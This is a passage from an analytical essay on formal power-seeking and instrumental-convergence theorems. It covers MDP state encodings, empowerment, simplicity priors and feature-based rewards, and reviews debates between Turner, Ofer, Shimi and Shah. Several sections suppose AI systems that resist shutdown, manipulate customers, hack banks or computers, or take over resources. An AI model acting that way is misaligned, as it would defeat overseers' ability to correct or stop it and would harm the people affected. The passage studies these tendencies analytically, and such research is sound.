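and the drift doesn't appear, because it moves the centre of the bell curve without changing its width. If the noise is the same in every state, each step contributes the same amount wherever the system is. The path entropy is then the same for every starting state, and the force is zero. Kappen says that the examples in the 2013 paper all have noise of this kind.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's own formula for the force supports his conclusion. It averages, over paths, the first random kick multiplied by the logarithm of the path's probability. With Gaussian noise of constant strength, every path has an equally probable partner with an equal and opposite first kick and the same later kicks, so their contributions cancel. The push that moved the particle to the centre of the box in the simulations must have come from something else, such as the treatment of the walls or the way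 the program estimated probabilities from sampled paths.

Path entropy counts histories, so, like an action log, it separates histories that end in the same state. For example, one particle might wander freely while a strong spring returns another to the same point before each random step. After 100 steps, the free particle's position has 100 times the variance, and the entropy of its final position is higher by ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 nats. The entropy of the 100-step path is the same for both, so only the entropy of the final position distinguishes the two situations.

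The effect of walls also depends on what the state includes. Kappen argues that elastic walls don't change path entropy, because each bouncing path is a mirror image of one that didn't bounce. This is correct if the state includes the particle's direction of motion, which shows whether the particle bounced. If the state includes only position, a path that bounced and one that didn't can merge at the same place. For a particle that starts right at the wall and takes one random step, this merging lowers the step's entropy by ln 2. Starting states near the wall then have lower path entropy than those in the middle, as the 2013 paper reported.

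Kappen adds that the path entropy can depend on the state if the walls absorb the particle. For example, suppose a walker stands on one of five squares in a row, moves one square left or right at each step, and falls off if it steps past either end. From the middle square, 12 of the 16 possible four-step walks stay on the board, but from an end square only 6 do. If a step past the end left the walker where it was, and the path included the attempt, there would be 16 walks from every square. The walker keeps its options open by staying away from the edge for the same reason as the agent in the tree, because at the edge it can lose the ability to move at all. Kappen also allows that the result may fail when part of the system is unobserved, which might explain the two puzzles with discs but not the simpler examples.

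As the time steps shrink towards zero, the entropy of each step falls without limit while the number of steps grows, and the total diverges. We can get a well-defined quantity by measuring the system's paths relative to those of a reference system with the same noise and a different drift. Kappen shows that this relative entropy can depend on the starting state, so it could produce a force. But it also depends on the reference drift, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

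## Does the agent's interface settle what the states are?

Turner answered these objections in a 2021 post, *MDPs are not subjective*, also published as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He argues that an AI agent comes with a state description, so nobody picks one freely. He writes that he once believed the objection himself.

Turner's argument starts from a trained agent's policy, a function that takes an input and returns an action, or a probability for each action. Designers have to decide what the inputs and outputs will be. The input might be a camera image or a video game's current screen, and the output might be a number from 1 to 10 sent to a motor or to the computer running the game. Turner calls these decisions the state encoding and the action encoding. Together they define an interface between the agent and its environment.

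After each action, the environment determines which input the agent receives next. Suppose that this depends only on the current input and the latest action. The inputs then behave as the states of an MDP, the possible outputs are its actions, and the environment supplies the transitions. An MDP without rewards has no other parts, so the theorist has nothing left to choose. Anyone who proposes a different model for the same agent must disagree about either how the environment behaves or which encodings the designers supplied.

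### Pac-Man's game-over screen

Turner applies this to Pac-Man, supposing that the game ends on a screen showing the final configuration. A critic might say that the game-over state after a collision with the red ghost is really "5 googolplex different terminal states". (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Turner agrees that if the encoding did separate that many variants, designers could write reward functions that distinguish them, and optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost at once. But he says that the encoding does not separate that many, and a rough calculation supports him. An image of 224 by 288 pixels, with 256 possible colours for each pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 155,360 forms. That is far fewer than a googolplex, so an encoding of that size cannot represent all the critic's states.

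As Turner says, how the designers built the game is a matter of fact, but the same example shows that the prediction can depend on a small design decision. The last screen shows where everything stood, so deaths in different places are different terminal states, and a player who stays alive can still choose among them. Suppose the designers had blanked the screen instead, so that every game ended in the same black image. If the player must die sooner or later, every move would then lead to the same terminal state, and an agent that cares only about the long run would have no reason to avoid the ghost.

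Turner sets aside events such as a hardware failure in the computer that runs the game, because he doesn't think they are worth modelling over the time that training takes. That is reasonable for a game, but the terminal state in his model is then the end of a game, whereas writers on AI risk worry about someone switching off the agent itself. An agent that has been switched off receives no further input, so its list of inputs has no entry for "off". A theorist who wants to predict whether the agent would resist being switched off has to add that state by hand and decide whether to add one state or several. One can argue that receiving no input is naturally a single case. This is plausible if the agent's goals concern only its inputs, but much less so if they concern what happens in the world after it is switched off.

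### Who chooses the interface?

Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. Shimi wrote that once someone has chosen an interface, the world more or less determines the model, but this only moves the subjectivity to the choice of interface. He sketched an encoding of Pac-Man with three states: the start, the red ghost, and "live-happily-ever-after". Moving away from the ghost and moving into it then each lead to one terminal state. Under independent rewards, each move is optimal with probability 1/2, so the tendency to avoid the ghost disappears.

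Shimi did think the choice of states was limited, because designers want few enough to keep the model simple and usable but enough for the agent to perform well. His three-state version has too few, since an agent that can't tell one part of the maze from another can't play. Ofer's example, in which the state includes a blog that nobody reads, is needlessly complex. Shimi doubted that there is one true encoding, but he expected the reasonable ones to be similar enough that predictions about power-seeking would probably hold despite the differences.

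Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict what will happen, he would take the underlying environment, consider the encodings that designers might supply, fix a distribution over reward functions for each, and see what the theorems imply. He also thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, though he did not claim this in his reply.

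A forecast needs that unclaimed step. Suppose that with full game screens, a player who avoids the ghost can still reach 1,000 long-run outcomes, and a player who doesn't can reach only one. Under independent rewards, the probability that dying at once is optimal is 1/1001, compared with 1/2 in the three-state version. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the designers will use game screens, and gives the remaining 10% to the three-state version, should put the probability at about 5%. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the three-state version, which the forecaster considers unlikely. Turner is right that nothing in the forecast is arbitrary once the forecaster has stated these beliefs, but they are beliefs about what designers will do, and they don't follow from the theorems or the physics.

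The problem of choosing states predates this dispute. Hutter (2008) observes in *Feature Markov Decision Processes* that general-purpose agents go through complicated sequences of observations, actions and rewards that do not form an MDP. He writes that extracting the right states from the observations was "an art performed by human designers", and he proposes a formal criterion so that a program could search for them. This supports Shimi, because a person or program still has to turn the observations an interface delivers into states.

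Shimi also worried about how anyone would test a claim like the one about 5 googolplex states. If the only test is to watch what optimal agents do, it comes too late to prevent a dangerous agent from being built. Turner answered that nobody has to run anything, because the dynamics and the encodings determine the model. He also found the reverse inference interesting, since an agent's tendencies are evidence about its encoding. His answer is convincing for Pac-Man, because anyone can read the game's code, but much less so for a robot with a camera. The robot's designers know every image the camera could send, but nobody has a table of which image follows which, because that depends on buildings, weather and other people.

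Another commenter objected on the basis of state abstraction, which merges states that an agent does not need to tell apart. An abstraction is model-irrelevant if the states it merges give the same reward and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. The commenter has since deleted the comments, so only the parts Turner quoted remain. In these, the commenter doubts that one abstraction could work for every task, and suspects that Turner's analysis fails whenever the reward is "decoupled from the agent's sensors", which the commenter expected to be the usual case. Turner replied that he needs no condition on abstractions, because giving the agent sensors and actions already completes the model. He asked for a concrete example, but the surviving text does not contain one.

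Suppose a cleaning robot sees only the room it is in, and its owner rewards it according to whether the whole flat is clean. Two situations with the same camera image can then earn different rewards. The interface still determines a list of inputs, but no reward function on that list matches what the owner rewards. This example doesn't affect Turner's argument, which is about how inputs follow one another. It does defeat any inference from how inputs follow one another to the agent's goals. Turner said in the thread that he was leaving aside how people express rewards in practice.

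### The salesperson chatbot

Ofer agreed that POWER should correlate with continued influence in any environment where the agent can lose its influence, but he denied that every real problem has such an environment. His example was a chatbot that sells things, where each episode is one exchange with a customer and the state is all the text written so far. If the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the conversation branches in the same way whatever the chatbot writes, and POWER under independent rewards is equal everywhere. Turner agreed but saw no problem, because in that setting there is no subgoal that most goals favour.

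Ofer replied that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer or hack the customer's computer, then gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that no agent is more capable than an optimal one, and that a model made only of text contains no resources to control.

Ofer turned out to have a larger model in mind. The state lists the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, the customer is a human in that world, and the laws of physics determine what comes next. The chatbot itself is outside this world, as in the unrolled tree, and its text appears there without a physical cause. The reward is the money the customer pays, perhaps over a long time. If some message would let the chatbot take over most of the world's computers and protect the payments against every risk, an optimal chatbot would send that message or do something else that serves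 the goal at least as well.

Turner answered by relabelling the states. If every sequence of messages leads to its own arrangement of atoms, we can name each arrangement after the sequence that produced it. The result is a machine that writes one string in slot 1, another in slot 2, and so on. We wouldn't expect most goals for such a machine to favour one string over another, and renaming states can't change which actions are optimal, so most goals in the atomic world don't favour a takeover either. Nothing in that world can stop the chatbot from writing, so a takeover doesn't add to what it can write. If one in a million possible first messages would start a takeover, an optimal chatbot with independent rewards would begin with such a message one time in a million, as often as a chatbot that writes at random.

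The argument is sound for the goals it covers, which assign rewards to arrangements of atoms without regard to what the arrangements contain. Ofer's chatbot has one particular goal. Turner granted that its optimal policy might be very complicated, but objected that a convergence claim has to hold for most goals. Ofer replied that we should weight each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI system that has it. By this point the interface was no longer in dispute, since both accepted the atomic model and its branching. They disagreed about which goals to average over.

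Turner pointed out that the tree is no longer regular if the chatbot can be shut down for writing something strange. The earlier comparison with an agent cut off after 5 steps then applies. If only one opening message would stop an operator from closing the conversation many turns early, that message leads to far more final states than all the other openings combined. When only final states have rewards, and those rewards are independent, that message is almost certain to be optimal.

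Interference that leaves the chatbot able to write has no such effect. Ofer suggested that people might shut down a process the chatbot had set off while it kept producing strings. When Turner asked how the agent had then been shut down, Ofer gave the example of a chatbot that gets a bank hacked so that enormous payments appear, until someone at the bank notices and shuts down the compromised system. This ruins the plan, but the chatbot can still reach all the same futures, like the robot in its box. In the model, it has not been shut down, although most people would say the bank had stopped it.

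This exchange depends heavily on the magic text. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A real chatbot runs on a computer that is part of the same world, and people can unplug it. Ofer wrote that it hadn't occurred to him that states in which the agent can prevent this would have more POWER. A more realistic version of his model therefore helps the convergence claim, since the agent can be interrupted and preventing that keeps more futures open. It helps the interface argument less, because the agent's sensors and the code that encodes their readings are also part of the world, and the agent's actions can change them. An interface that the agent can alter can't serve as the fixed list of states from which the analysis begins.

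### Partial observation and memory

Turner's reply is strongest for game-playing programs. A chess program has the entire state if it receives the position, the player to move, the castling and en passant rights, and the record needed for the drawing rules. A single screen of Pac-Man omits part of the state. In the arcade game, the ghosts alternate between chasing the player and retreating to their corners on a timer that the screen doesn't show, so the same screen and the same move can lead to different screens. Designers can fix this by giving the program the contents of the game's memory.

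A robot's interface doesn't settle what the states are, because its camera can't see through walls. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, most real-world tasks are partially observable. Turner thinks his argument also holds for partially observable MDPs, in which hidden states produce the agent's observations. It does hold for the observations, which the interface lists, but not for the hidden states. For example, a hidden terminal state in which the camera always sends a dark image could be split into a million states that all send the same image. No experiment through the interface could tell the two models apart. If rewards attach to images, the split changes nothing. If they attach to hidden states, the agent has a million outcomes instead of one wherever it can control which state it reaches. Turner's own procedure starts with an underlying environment that he assumes is Markovian, so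 it starts with a state description that no interface has supplied.

A theorist could avoid hidden states by using the agent's whole history of inputs and outputs as the state. This always satisfies the Markov condition, because it leaves out nothing the agent has seen or done. But no two histories are the same, so the states form the unrolled tree, now with the action log inside the interface instead of in an unread blog. Chatbots built on language models normally work this way, since the input at each turn contains the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own messages. If we apply Turner's rule strictly to a chatbot that nothing can interrupt, independent rewards make each possible message equally likely to be optimal.

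Shortening the memory merges some states again. If the chatbot sees only the last ten messages, two conversations that differ only in earlier messages give it the same input. But the customer may remember those messages and answer accordingly. The next input then depends on more than the present input and the latest message, so inputs no longer meet the condition for counting as states.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring raise a further difficulty about histories. Theoretical models of general intelligence typically give the agent a perfect memory of its entire interaction with the environment, but in the real world the memory is part of the environment, which can modify it. If someone edits a chatbot's stored conversation, two different histories can lead to the same input. Whether the edit merges two states depends on whether "history" means what happened or what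 the memory now contains.

Some agents also have goals about things they never observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a post that develops a theory for such agents, describes Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually doesn't see the result when it happens, and may never see it. Similarly, a machine built to make paperclips doesn't always perceive all of them. If two of Alice's donations bring identical receipts but only one saves a life, her interface registers a single outcome, even though she cares about the difference.

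### Empowerment

One measure of an agent's options accepts dependence on the interface from the start. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 under the name of empowerment, and Christoph Salge and colleagues later developed it further. It measures how much the agent's actions can affect what its own sensors will register. For a state s and a horizon of n steps,

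Eₙ(s) = max Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)]

Here a is a sequence of n actions, o is the sensor reading after the last of them, and the sum runs over all pairs of a and o. The sum is the mutual information between actions and readings, which measures, in bits, how much the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the action sequences. The formula contains no reward function.

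If the world is deterministic, each action sequence leads to one sensor reading, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach any of 16 positions on a circular track has 4 bits of empowerment if its sensor reports the exact position. If the sensor reports only which half of the track the robot is on, the robot has 1 bit, although it can still reach all 16 positions.

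A noisy sensor has much the same effect as a coarser one. Suppose the sensor on the track reports the true position or one of the two neighbouring positions, each with probability 1/3. The robot's empowerment is then log₂ 16 − log₂ 3, or about 2.4 bits, as if it had 5⅓ positions to choose from. A robot with only six positions and a perfect sensor has more, about 2.6 bits.

Changing only the type of sensor can also reverse a comparison between two places. In a grey corridor, a robot can move to any of 16 distances from the end wall. In a round room, it can only turn on the spot to face any of four equally distant panels in different colours. With a range finder, the robot has 4 bits in the corridor and none in the room, but with a camera that reports only the average colour, it has none in the corridor and 2 bits in the room.

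Because empowerment depends on what the agent can sense, it avoids some of the trouble at fine physical resolution. The prisoner whose movements stir the air in 10²⁰ different ways gains almost no empowerment from them, because he can't sense the differences. But the trouble returns if the agent can see a log of its own actions. If the prisoner has a keypad with ten keys and a display of his last 20 key presses, his empowerment over 20 steps is 20 × log₂ 10, or about 66 bits, the most that any agent with ten actions per step can have. A ruler with the same keypad and display also has about 66 bits. A chatbot that sees its own messages is in the same position.

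In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues compare empowerment with POWER and criticize empowerment on different grounds. It requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, it ignores the agent's discount rate, and its value may never settle as the horizon grows. In the earlier example of a hub with two spokes, an agent that starts at the hub and must keep moving can be at either spoke after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number of steps it must be back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. The hub's POWER under uniform rewards, however, settles at 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

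Their other example concerns control over the path. In a simplified version, an agent passes through one of two black states and ends in one of two red ones. In the first version, the choice of black state determines the red one. In the second, the agent chooses each separately. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions at every horizon, because the agent can bring about either of two readings at each stage. If the left black state and the right red state each carry a reward of 1, the agent can collect both in the second version but only one in the first, where left leads to left. POWER is at least as high in the second version for most reward functions, and strictly higher under independent rewards. Turner and colleagues say that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence over whole trajectories, but they consider POWER better suited to MDPs.

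None of these criticisms is about the dependence on sensors, and POWER shares that dependence if the agent's inputs are its states. A robot with a sharper camera then has more states, and its POWER can change even though the robot can do nothing new. The sharper camera might also pick up the tracks its wheels leave in the carpet, which would give it an action log. Advocates of empowerment can accept this, because they aim to measure control as the agent perceives it. But Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and people who worry about powerful AI systems mean control over the world, whether or not the system's sensors register it.

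## Which differences between outcomes an agent's goals can register

An agent can sense differences that don't matter to its goals. The prisoner with a keypad can see which of 10²⁰ key sequences he has entered, but he probably wants to leave his cell and doesn't care which keys he pressed. This suggests another rule for listing states, under which two situations count as different outcomes only if the agent's goal could rank one above the other. The rule has to refer to a class of goals that the agent might have, because the argument starts from the assumption that nobody knows its actual goal. Someone must then specify which goals the class excludes.

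### The same goals with and without a log

Turner used this idea against Ofer's action log, a record of commands that makes every sequence of actions lead to its own state. In a model without the log, each state gets an independently drawn reward. Adding the log splits each state into many, one for each record that can go with it, and they all keep the original state's reward. Since the log then affects neither what happens next nor the reward, any action that was optimal without it is still optimal.

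In the eight-state example, an agent that shuts down at once can still end up with any of 3¹⁹, or about 1.16 billion, different logs after 20 commands. Under the inherited rewards, these logs all have the same reward, so they count as a single outcome again. If the discount rate is close to 1 and the log is long enough that what happens after its last entry matters little, the probabilities return to about 0.47 for right, 0.29 for left and 0.24 for shutdown. Each probability was 1/3 when every logged state had its own independent reward.

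Inherited rewards are a very unusual sample of the reward functions that the logged model allows. If each logged state's reward were drawn separately from a continuous distribution, the probability that even two matched exactly would be zero, yet billions of inherited rewards match. Turner therefore describes the inherited distribution as making strong assumptions about structure, although it looked like the most neutral choice in the original model. In the original model, "we know nothing about the agent's goal" means that the goal could be anything that ignores the log, while in the logged model it means that the goal could be anything at all.

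### What the log shows

Ofer thought the result absurd. One can add a log to any model, however large, and the log is a tiny part of the world that influences nothing. He argued that if adding a log were enough to eliminate convergence, the convergence claim could never have meant much.

Turner replied that the log's structure matters, not its size, because a logged state divides neatly into the history of actions and everything else. Ofer answered, correctly, that no neat division is needed, because the tree appears whenever the history can be recovered from the state.

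Turner also argued that the log makes it easy to reward any behaviour. A designer who wants a particular sequence of actions can give a reward of 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. This is harder without a log. Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward function on Pac-Man's ordinary states that would make it optimal, with little discounting, to begin by circling the maze counterclockwise. Such functions exist, but it is not obvious how to write one. Ofer was not persuaded, arguing that a reward function that gives every state the same number is also easy to write and also favours nothing, yet nobody takes it as evidence against convergence.

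Turner and Ofer agreed about the mathematics and largely about what to expect from real systems. As with the chatbot, Turner used "instrumental convergence" to mean convergence among most goals in a given model, while Ofer meant convergence among the AI systems that people are likely to meet. Putting a diary in a room doesn't change which systems people are likely to meet. Turner also wrote that he expected convergence in practice because the goals people might give an AI are highly structured.

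Ofer's usage seems better suited to prediction, but it relies on a claim about agents that cannot be derived from the graph of states. The tendency to avoid shutdown persists when the log is included only because real goals depend little, if at all, on logs.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

Ofer proposed using a simplicity prior, which gives a reward function more weight the shorter its description. In the usual version, a function whose shortest program has L bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

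With two actions and n steps, there are 2ⁿ possible logs. A reward function that assigns each log a 0 or a 1 with no pattern takes about 2ⁿ bits to write down, or 1,048,576 bits for 20 steps. A function that depends only on which room the agent is in takes a few bits. Ofer concluded that only a tiny fraction of the functions that depend on the log are simple.

Turner pointed out that there are still many simple goals that depend on the log. "Reward 1 if the third command was left" is about as short as a goal can be, and there is a similar goal for every command at every step. Suppose half of the weight falls on goals that don't depend on the log, and the other half on goals that do, split equally among the three first moves. Going right is then optimal with probability 0.40, going left with 0.31, and shutting down with 0.29, so the original tendency remains but is weaker.

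The assumption that log-reading goals favour the three moves equally is also doubtful. "Always send command 1" is shorter than a goal that demands command 2 at first and command 1 afterwards, so a simplicity prior would probably favour goals that start with command 1. Command 1 could be any of the three moves, depending on how an engineer numbered them. If it is shutdown, the prior would give more weight to goals that favour shutdown, for a reason unrelated to what the agent can do afterwards.

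Weighting goals by simplicity also weakens the argument from counting outcomes. In 2021, Turner derived a bound from the swap that turns a reward function favouring shutdown into one favouring survival. A program for the swapped function consists of the original program plus k bits that carry out the swap, so the goals that favour survival have at least 2⁻ᵏ times the total weight of those that favour shutdown. If k is 100, that factor is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Turner thought the true figure was far higher, because the bound considers only one swap and one way of computing each function, but he did not prove a higher bound.

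The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah hoped that more options would strengthen the result. If survival offers N copies of the shutdown option, each goal that favours shutdown has N swapped versions that favour survival. A commenter answered that a program must specify which of the N swaps to use, which takes about log₂ N bits. Each swapped version then has 1/N of the weight, so their total weight is the same as with one copy. With a million copies, for example, each version needs about 20 more bits. The commenter added that the program must also contain a description of the environment, which would take far more than 100 bits, and Shah withdrew the claim.

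Under a simplicity prior, a group of outcomes doesn't get more weight just because it is larger. The weight also depends on how short the outcomes' descriptions are, which depends on the language. Suppose each goal is to reach one of the four terminal states in Turner's graph, which has one below and three on the right. If a language numbers the states from 00 to 11, the lower one gets a quarter of the weight. If the first bit instead gives the side and further bits give the state within it, the lower one gets half. Description lengths in any two general programming languages differ by at most a constant number of bits, because an interpreter for one can be written in the other. But weight falls exponentially with description length, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

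For the chatbot, Ofer proposed weighting each goal by the chance of meeting an AI that has it. This weighting doesn't depend on a language, but it requires a forecast of AIs' goals. Given that forecast, the number of outcomes has no separate effect.

### When every behaviour serves some goal

Shah's own contribution to the subject, from 2018, concerns the widest class of goals. Some writers on AI risk had argued from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. They inferred that a sufficiently intelligent agent would look like a maximiser, and that maximisers are dangerous. Shah showed how little the first step excludes. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function on histories and actions:

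U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, or one that follows a table of random choices.

A researcher who had used a similar construction noted that it needs a small repair if the agent's history can end. Suppose there are 20 steps, and the agent gets one point for each step on which it follows the policy. If the policy leads to a shutdown at step 3, following it yields 3 points. An agent that avoids the shutdown gets nothing for step 3 but can follow the policy for the remaining 17 steps, for a total of 19. The policy therefore isn't optimal for its own utility function. If the agent instead gets no more points after its first departure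 from the policy, avoiding the shutdown yields only 2, and the construction works. Shah said that he had been assuming a history without an end.

The same freedom defeats attempts to show that an agent is inconsistent. One such attempt uses a money pump, a cycle of trades that drains money from an agent with circular preferences. Someone might pay a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple. If outcomes include the history, these trades don't show circular preferences, because the second apple is a different outcome from the first. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped its passengers. A passenger who pays for several flights and ends up back at home isn't worried, because they wanted to travel.

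Shah's construction shows only that every behaviour is optimal for some goal. This also holds in coarse models, where a reward of 1 for shutdown makes shutdown optimal, and it is compatible with most goals favouring survival. The convergence claim becomes empty when, in addition, no first move is optimal for more goals than another. This happens in the unrolled tree, where the reshufflings of any reward function favour each first move equally often.

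How fine the outcomes must be for this to happen is not obvious, because the effect doesn't grow steadily. Turner worked out an example in which an agent looks at a small black-and-white image for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning that its later actions no longer change the image. With four pixels, and independent values for the outcomes, the comparison between dying and flipping the second pixel instead goes as follows:

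| What the goal ranks | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Probability that dying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last image | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| The whole series of images | 1 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The series of images and actions | 3 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1/2 |

(Turner gives 16 last images for the survivor. But exactly one pixel flips at each step, so after 50 steps the number of white pixels has to be even or has to be odd, depending on the first image, and only half of the 16 are possible.)

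As outcomes are distinguished more finely, dying at first becomes optimal for almost no goals, then becomes as likely to be optimal as any other choice. The last two rows differ very little. If the camera also showed the agent's most recent command, goals about images would become goals about images and actions, and the tendency to survive would disappear.

Shah still thought AI systems could be harmful, because people were likely to build agents that pursue outcomes. He expected this for practical reasons that don't follow from any consistency theorem. One critic replied that training which grades results would weed out agents that run in circles for its own sake. That may well be right, and it would give a reason to exclude goals about histories, but the reason would again come from how agents acquire their goals.

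### Goals that register detail a little

The goals considered so far give fine detail either no weight or as much weight as everything else. Real goals might lie in between. Let the reward of a fine state be v + sε, where v is the coarse value shared by all states that look alike, ε is drawn independently for each fine state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s sets how much the detail matters. Turner's inherited rewards are the case s = 0. When s is very large, the rewards of different fine states are practically independent.

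An agent that can choose among N look-alikes gets v + sM, where M is the largest of the N draws. A short argument limits M. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ N exp(t²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because exp(tM) is one of the N terms exp(tε), so it can't exceed their sum, and each term averages exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), and so

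E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N)

For a million look-alikes, the upper limit is 5.3 and the true average is about 4.9. The average is 3.2 for a thousand look-alikes and only about 7 for a trillion.

We again split the lower terminal state in Turner's graph into a million states, but not the three on the right. When the rewards were all independent, going right was optimal with probability 3/1,000,003. Suppose instead that the four coarse values are uniform on [0, 1], and each fine state's reward is its coarse value plus its own noise. The second column of the table uses normal noise, and the third uses uniform noise between −s and s.

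| Size of the noise, s | Going right is optimal (normal noise) | Going right is optimal (bounded noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

The fine detail overturns the coarse count when the gain from choosing among look-alikes, roughly s√(2 ln N), is larger than the typical gap between coarse values. For a million look-alikes and normal noise, s must exceed about 0.05, a twentieth of the range of the coarse values. If s is 0.01, going down becomes the likelier choice only with more than 10¹³⁰ look-alikes. Bounded noise can never add more than its bound, however many look-alikes there are, so going right remains the likelier choice until s reaches about 0.3.

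These results depend on how often extreme draws occur. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, the best of a million draws is about 14s. If the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x², the best of a million averages about 1,800s, and even a very slight interest in detail is enough to determine the agent's choice. It seems safe to assume that most people's interest in where dust settles is bounded and low. It is much less clear whether the same is true of an arbitrary AI system.

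N counts only the look-alikes the agent can choose between. An agent with ten commands and 20 steps has at most 10²⁰ sequences, for which the best draw averages about 9.3, so with s = 0.01 the detail that distinguishes the look-alikes is worth at most about 0.09. If N counted all physical states, it could be far larger. A litre of air has roughly 10 to the power of 10²³ of them, which makes √(2 ln N) about 7 × 10¹¹. An agent that could pick the exact arrangement of the molecules would then care about little else, even if it gave the arrangement a weight of only one part in a hundred billion.

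Choosing also requires foresight. Suppose the agent can only estimate each ε, and its estimates have correlation ρ with the true values. If it picks the look-alike with the highest estimate, its average gain is ρs times E[M], where ρ is 1 with perfect foresight and 0 for the prisoner stirring the air.

A log that keeps recording after shutdown has another effect, because it gives look-alikes to every option. In the eight-state world with 20 commands, suppose that only the final state has a reward. Shutting down first leaves 3¹⁹ possible logs, and the best of them adds about 6.1s. An outcome with a third as many logs would gain 5.9s. These gains nearly cancel, so if s is small compared with the gaps between rooms, the best action depends on the rooms. A goal can therefore register the whole log even though the log has little influence on which action is best. For Turner and Ofer, the question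 becomes how much weight a real goal gives to the log entries compared with the rest of the world, which one could at least hope to find out about a particular system.

### Rewards built from features

People who design reward functions rarely choose a separate number for each state. They give Pac-Man points for eating dots, or a robot hand points for solving a Rubik's cube. In 2022 Turner extended his results to rewards of this kind. He supposed that each state has a list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, and that the reward is a weighted sum:

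R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + …

The uncertainty is now about the weights α, and "most goals" means most reshufflings of the weights among the features.

In his example, the agent can go left to two resting places, one with a triangle and one blank, or right to three, one with a circle, one with a star and one blank. If each place had its own independent reward, going right would be optimal with probability 3/5. If the reward depends only on the shape, there is one weight per shape, and two of the three shapes are on the right. If at least one weight is positive and no two are equal, the agent goes to the shape with the largest weight, which is on the right in two-thirds of the ways to assign the weights to the shapes. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank place, and each side has one, so left and right tie. When each weight is independently equally likely to be positive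 or negative, going right is therefore strictly better with probability 7/12, going left is strictly better with probability 7/24, and the two tie with probability 1/8.

The 2021 theorems relied on swapping states, and the feature version needs that swap to carry over to the features. Turner's condition is that swapping two states and then reading off the features gives the same list as reading off the features and then swapping two feature labels. The example meets this condition. If we start with the triangle state, swapping it for the circle state and then reading off the features gives "circle". Reading off "triangle" first and then swapping the labels "triangle" and "circle" also gives "circle". When this works for every state involved, we can reshuffle weights just as we reshuffled rewards, and the theorems still apply.

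Two options can match as graphs and still differ for an agent whose goals depend on features of states. Suppose the agent values a state at α₁x + α₂y, where x and y are its coordinates. By going left it can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and by going right it can reach (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two sides have the same graph structure, so counting states gives a tie. But the only way to relabel the features is to exchange x with y, and that doesn't turn the left-hand states into the right-hand ones. Going right is better exactly when 2α₁ + α₂ is positive. If both weights are positive, going right is better even after the weights are swapped, and if both are negative, going left is. Predicting which way the agent will go therefore requires knowing the likely signs of the weights, which the graph doesn't show.

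Features can also eliminate a tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", half of the reshufflings favour survival, even in a world with a thousand "alive" states for every "dead" one. Choosing features is another way of merging states, so it can change the count in the same way, but here the merging describes something definite, namely what the designers reward.

Turner applied the same reasoning to training an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. He argued that if any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource and therefore to stay in the game, while if all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no reason to avoid losing. A commenter objected that an agent with large starting stocks and negative weights might first cripple its opponent, so that nobody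 could interfere while it got rid of its resources. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but said it would not in the standard one, where the starting stocks are small.

His most general version does not use features. It starts from any set of plausible goals and a swap that turns goals favouring the smaller side into goals favouring the larger one. If the swap turns every plausible goal that favours the smaller side into another plausible goal, then at least half of the plausible variants of any goal favour the larger side or are indifferent. For example, swapping "off" with "in room C" turns the goal of staying off into the goal of staying in C, and someone might give a robot either goal.

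The tie in the logged model depends on a much stranger swap, which exchanges every log that begins with shutdown for the corresponding log that begins with going right. Applied to the goal of being in C, the swap produces a goal that rewards a robot for being switched off, provided that the commands it sent after shutdown would have taken it to C if it had gone right at the start. A designer who would never write such a goal has no reason to expect the tie.

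## The Dreamland example and other philosophical treatments

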